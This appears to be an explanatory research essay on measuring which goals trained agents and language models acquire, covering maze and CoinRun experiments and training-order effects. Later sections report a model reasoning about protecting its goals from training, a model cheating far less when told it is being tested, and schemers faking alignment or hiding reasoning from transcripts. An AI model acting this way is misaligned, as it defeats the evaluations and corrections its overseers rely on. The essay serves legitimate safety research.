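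Seed frequencies accurately measure differences of a few bits, while the other measures cover a wider range less accurately. A researcher can use both by estimating β from how seed frequencies respond to small, known changes in length, and using the other measures only for differences far larger than their error. A claimed difference of 50 bits is too large to measure from seed frequencies and too small to measure with most other methods in a large network.

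### Which part of the network holds the goal?

Most of these measures score a whole network or its behaviour, and there is no agreed way to isolate a goal inside one. Each CoinRun agent, for example, consisted of an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was at the wall where the coin used to be. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable, and in all 114 episodes in which the agent reached it, the actor went through and kept going right. The critic's goal seemed to be the wall, while the actor's seemed to be going right. "The agent's goal" could therefore refer to either, and their descriptions may differ in length.

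Langosco and colleagues also offer a formal definition that uses only behaviour. It compares the probability of an agent's path if the agent is pursuing some reward, averaged over many possible rewards, with the path's probability under policies that pursue nothing. If the first probability is higher but the agent earns little of the intended reward, the agent counts as having misgeneralized. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each reward the agent might be pursuing. This worked in a small grid where the only possible goals were squares to reach. The calculation is intractable in large environments. It also requires a prior over goals, which is what the dispute is about.

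The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* conjectures that agents learn the goal that takes the fewest parameters to encode, and suggests training a few hundred networks to test this. It also notes that parameters encode a policy (a rule for choosing actions) rather than a goal as such. Both simple and complicated policies can serve a simple goal. In the warehouse, "collect lit objects" and "approach bright pixels" might both count as the lamp goal, so researchers should specify which behaviours they treat as one goal.

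### The order of training

A commenter on the post suspected that the order in which networks learn things matters more than the size of the final region. Brown and Young have since tested the effect of order by training agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, then training copies of them to reach a different one. They then had each agent choose between the two objects in each of 276 pairs, most of which it had not encountered in training.

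The agents' choices were coherent, in that a single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. The choices also depended on training history. After training on a second goal, agents still valued features of the first, even when the second goal lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, agents learned to value the second goal's new feature less.

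Brown and Young explain this with a simple model. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the value of the goal object until it reaches a fixed level. Suppose, for example, that the level is 4 and all features gain value equally fast. Training on a red cross gives red 2 and cross 2. A black cross is then already worth 2, so training on it adds 1 to black and 1 to cross. The agent ends with red at 2 and black at 1. Training on the same objects in the opposite order gives red 1 and black 2, which reverses the agent's preference.

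A fuller version of the model, with 57 fitted parameters shared by all 298 agents, predicted their choices well. A version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order had a real but fairly small effect. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so their results don't give the frequencies that an estimate in bits requires.

A researcher could test path dependence by training some agents on the list goal and others on the lamp goal, then training both groups on the ambiguous task. If the length of the final solution decides the outcome, both groups should end up with the same goal, given enough training. If each group keeps its original goal, the training path matters more than the length. Soligo and colleagues ran a one-sided version of this test when they removed the penalty from a narrow model and found that it became generally misaligned.

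The same test bears on a disagreement about scheming. A schemer behaves the same in training under any goal that leads it to behave well, so penalties on the weights might slowly replace its goal with one that has a shorter description. Some alignment researchers expect this to turn schemers into aligned models, because a model could drop the extra goal and value good behaviour directly. Others reply that specifying good behaviour as a goal might take a longer description than the goal it replaces.

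### Models that reason about their training

The design assumes that agents don't know they are in a test and don't try to influence what training does to them. But in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that this language model occasionally reasoned about how its answers might shape future models. They found this while reading transcripts of standard evaluations for the safety organisation Apollo Research. For instance, GLM-5.3 considered that training could reinforce a misaligned action and make such actions more likely later. They had not tried to elicit this reasoning, and the environments did not mention training.

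In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to think it was protecting goals that its developers wanted. The same reasoning could help a schemer protect a misaligned goal. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit developed during reinforcement learning from reasoning about how to get reward. They want researchers to look for it throughout training as well as in the finished model.

Such reasoning would undermine the test at two points. During training, if a model acts to preserve its current goal, the goal that training selects depends on the model's strategy as well as on the inductive bias. Lengthening a rival goal's description might then have no effect on which goal is selected, even if training favours goals with short descriptions. In the final comparison, a model that recognizes that it is being tested can behave as if it had the intended goal.

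Early evidence suggests that a model can behave very differently when it recognizes a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when an added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. That is a change of about 2.8 bits in log-odds, more than twice the preference in the warehouse illustration. The author calls the work very tentative. If the episodes that separate two goals look more like a test than the training episodes do, the resulting change in behaviour could be mistaken for a preference between goals.

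Researchers can reduce the problem by making test episodes look like training episodes and by reading the model's reasoning at several stages of training. A model could still do such reasoning without writing it down, so its absence from the transcript is only weak reassurance.

### Do small tests transfer?

Small tests can bear on the premise that SGD favours short solutions, in a stated measure, because it is meant to hold for neural networks generally. If it failed in small ones, its defenders would at least have to say where it starts to hold. Some patterns have also carried over between settings. Lovering and colleagues found the same trend in a small network trained from scratch and in four pretrained language models. Brown and Young's model, fitted only to agents trained in one stage, predicted the choices of agents trained in two stages. Small tests are also practical to repeat with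 hundreds of seeds, and researchers learned from them to use baselines for how often agents pick up coins and gems by accident.

One reason to doubt that these measurements bear on scheming is that details of the setup decided several of the maze results. The choice between a gem and a line depended partly on which colour grid an agent happened to use, and nothing in a large language model corresponds to the choice of grid. The goals in mazes are also visible features of objects, whereas a schemer's goal need not appear in its training episodes. Maze tests leave out the extra machinery that scheming requires and the world model that a schemer's goal would refer to.

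Rare outcomes are another difficulty. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, varying only the seed, and found only one capable agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Developers of the largest models can't repeat all of training hundreds of times, so they wouldn't know whether their one model was typical. They could repeat fine-tuning from the same pretrained weights, which would cover the choices made in that stage.

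Small tests would be more informative about large models if researchers repeated step 5 at several model sizes. If β stayed the same or changed smoothly, they would have some reason to extrapolate it. The trend could still break where models begin to reason about training or recognize tests. In peralice's experiment, the line about the benchmark lowered Fable 5.1's cheating rate only from 57% to 53%, but had a large effect on the next version.
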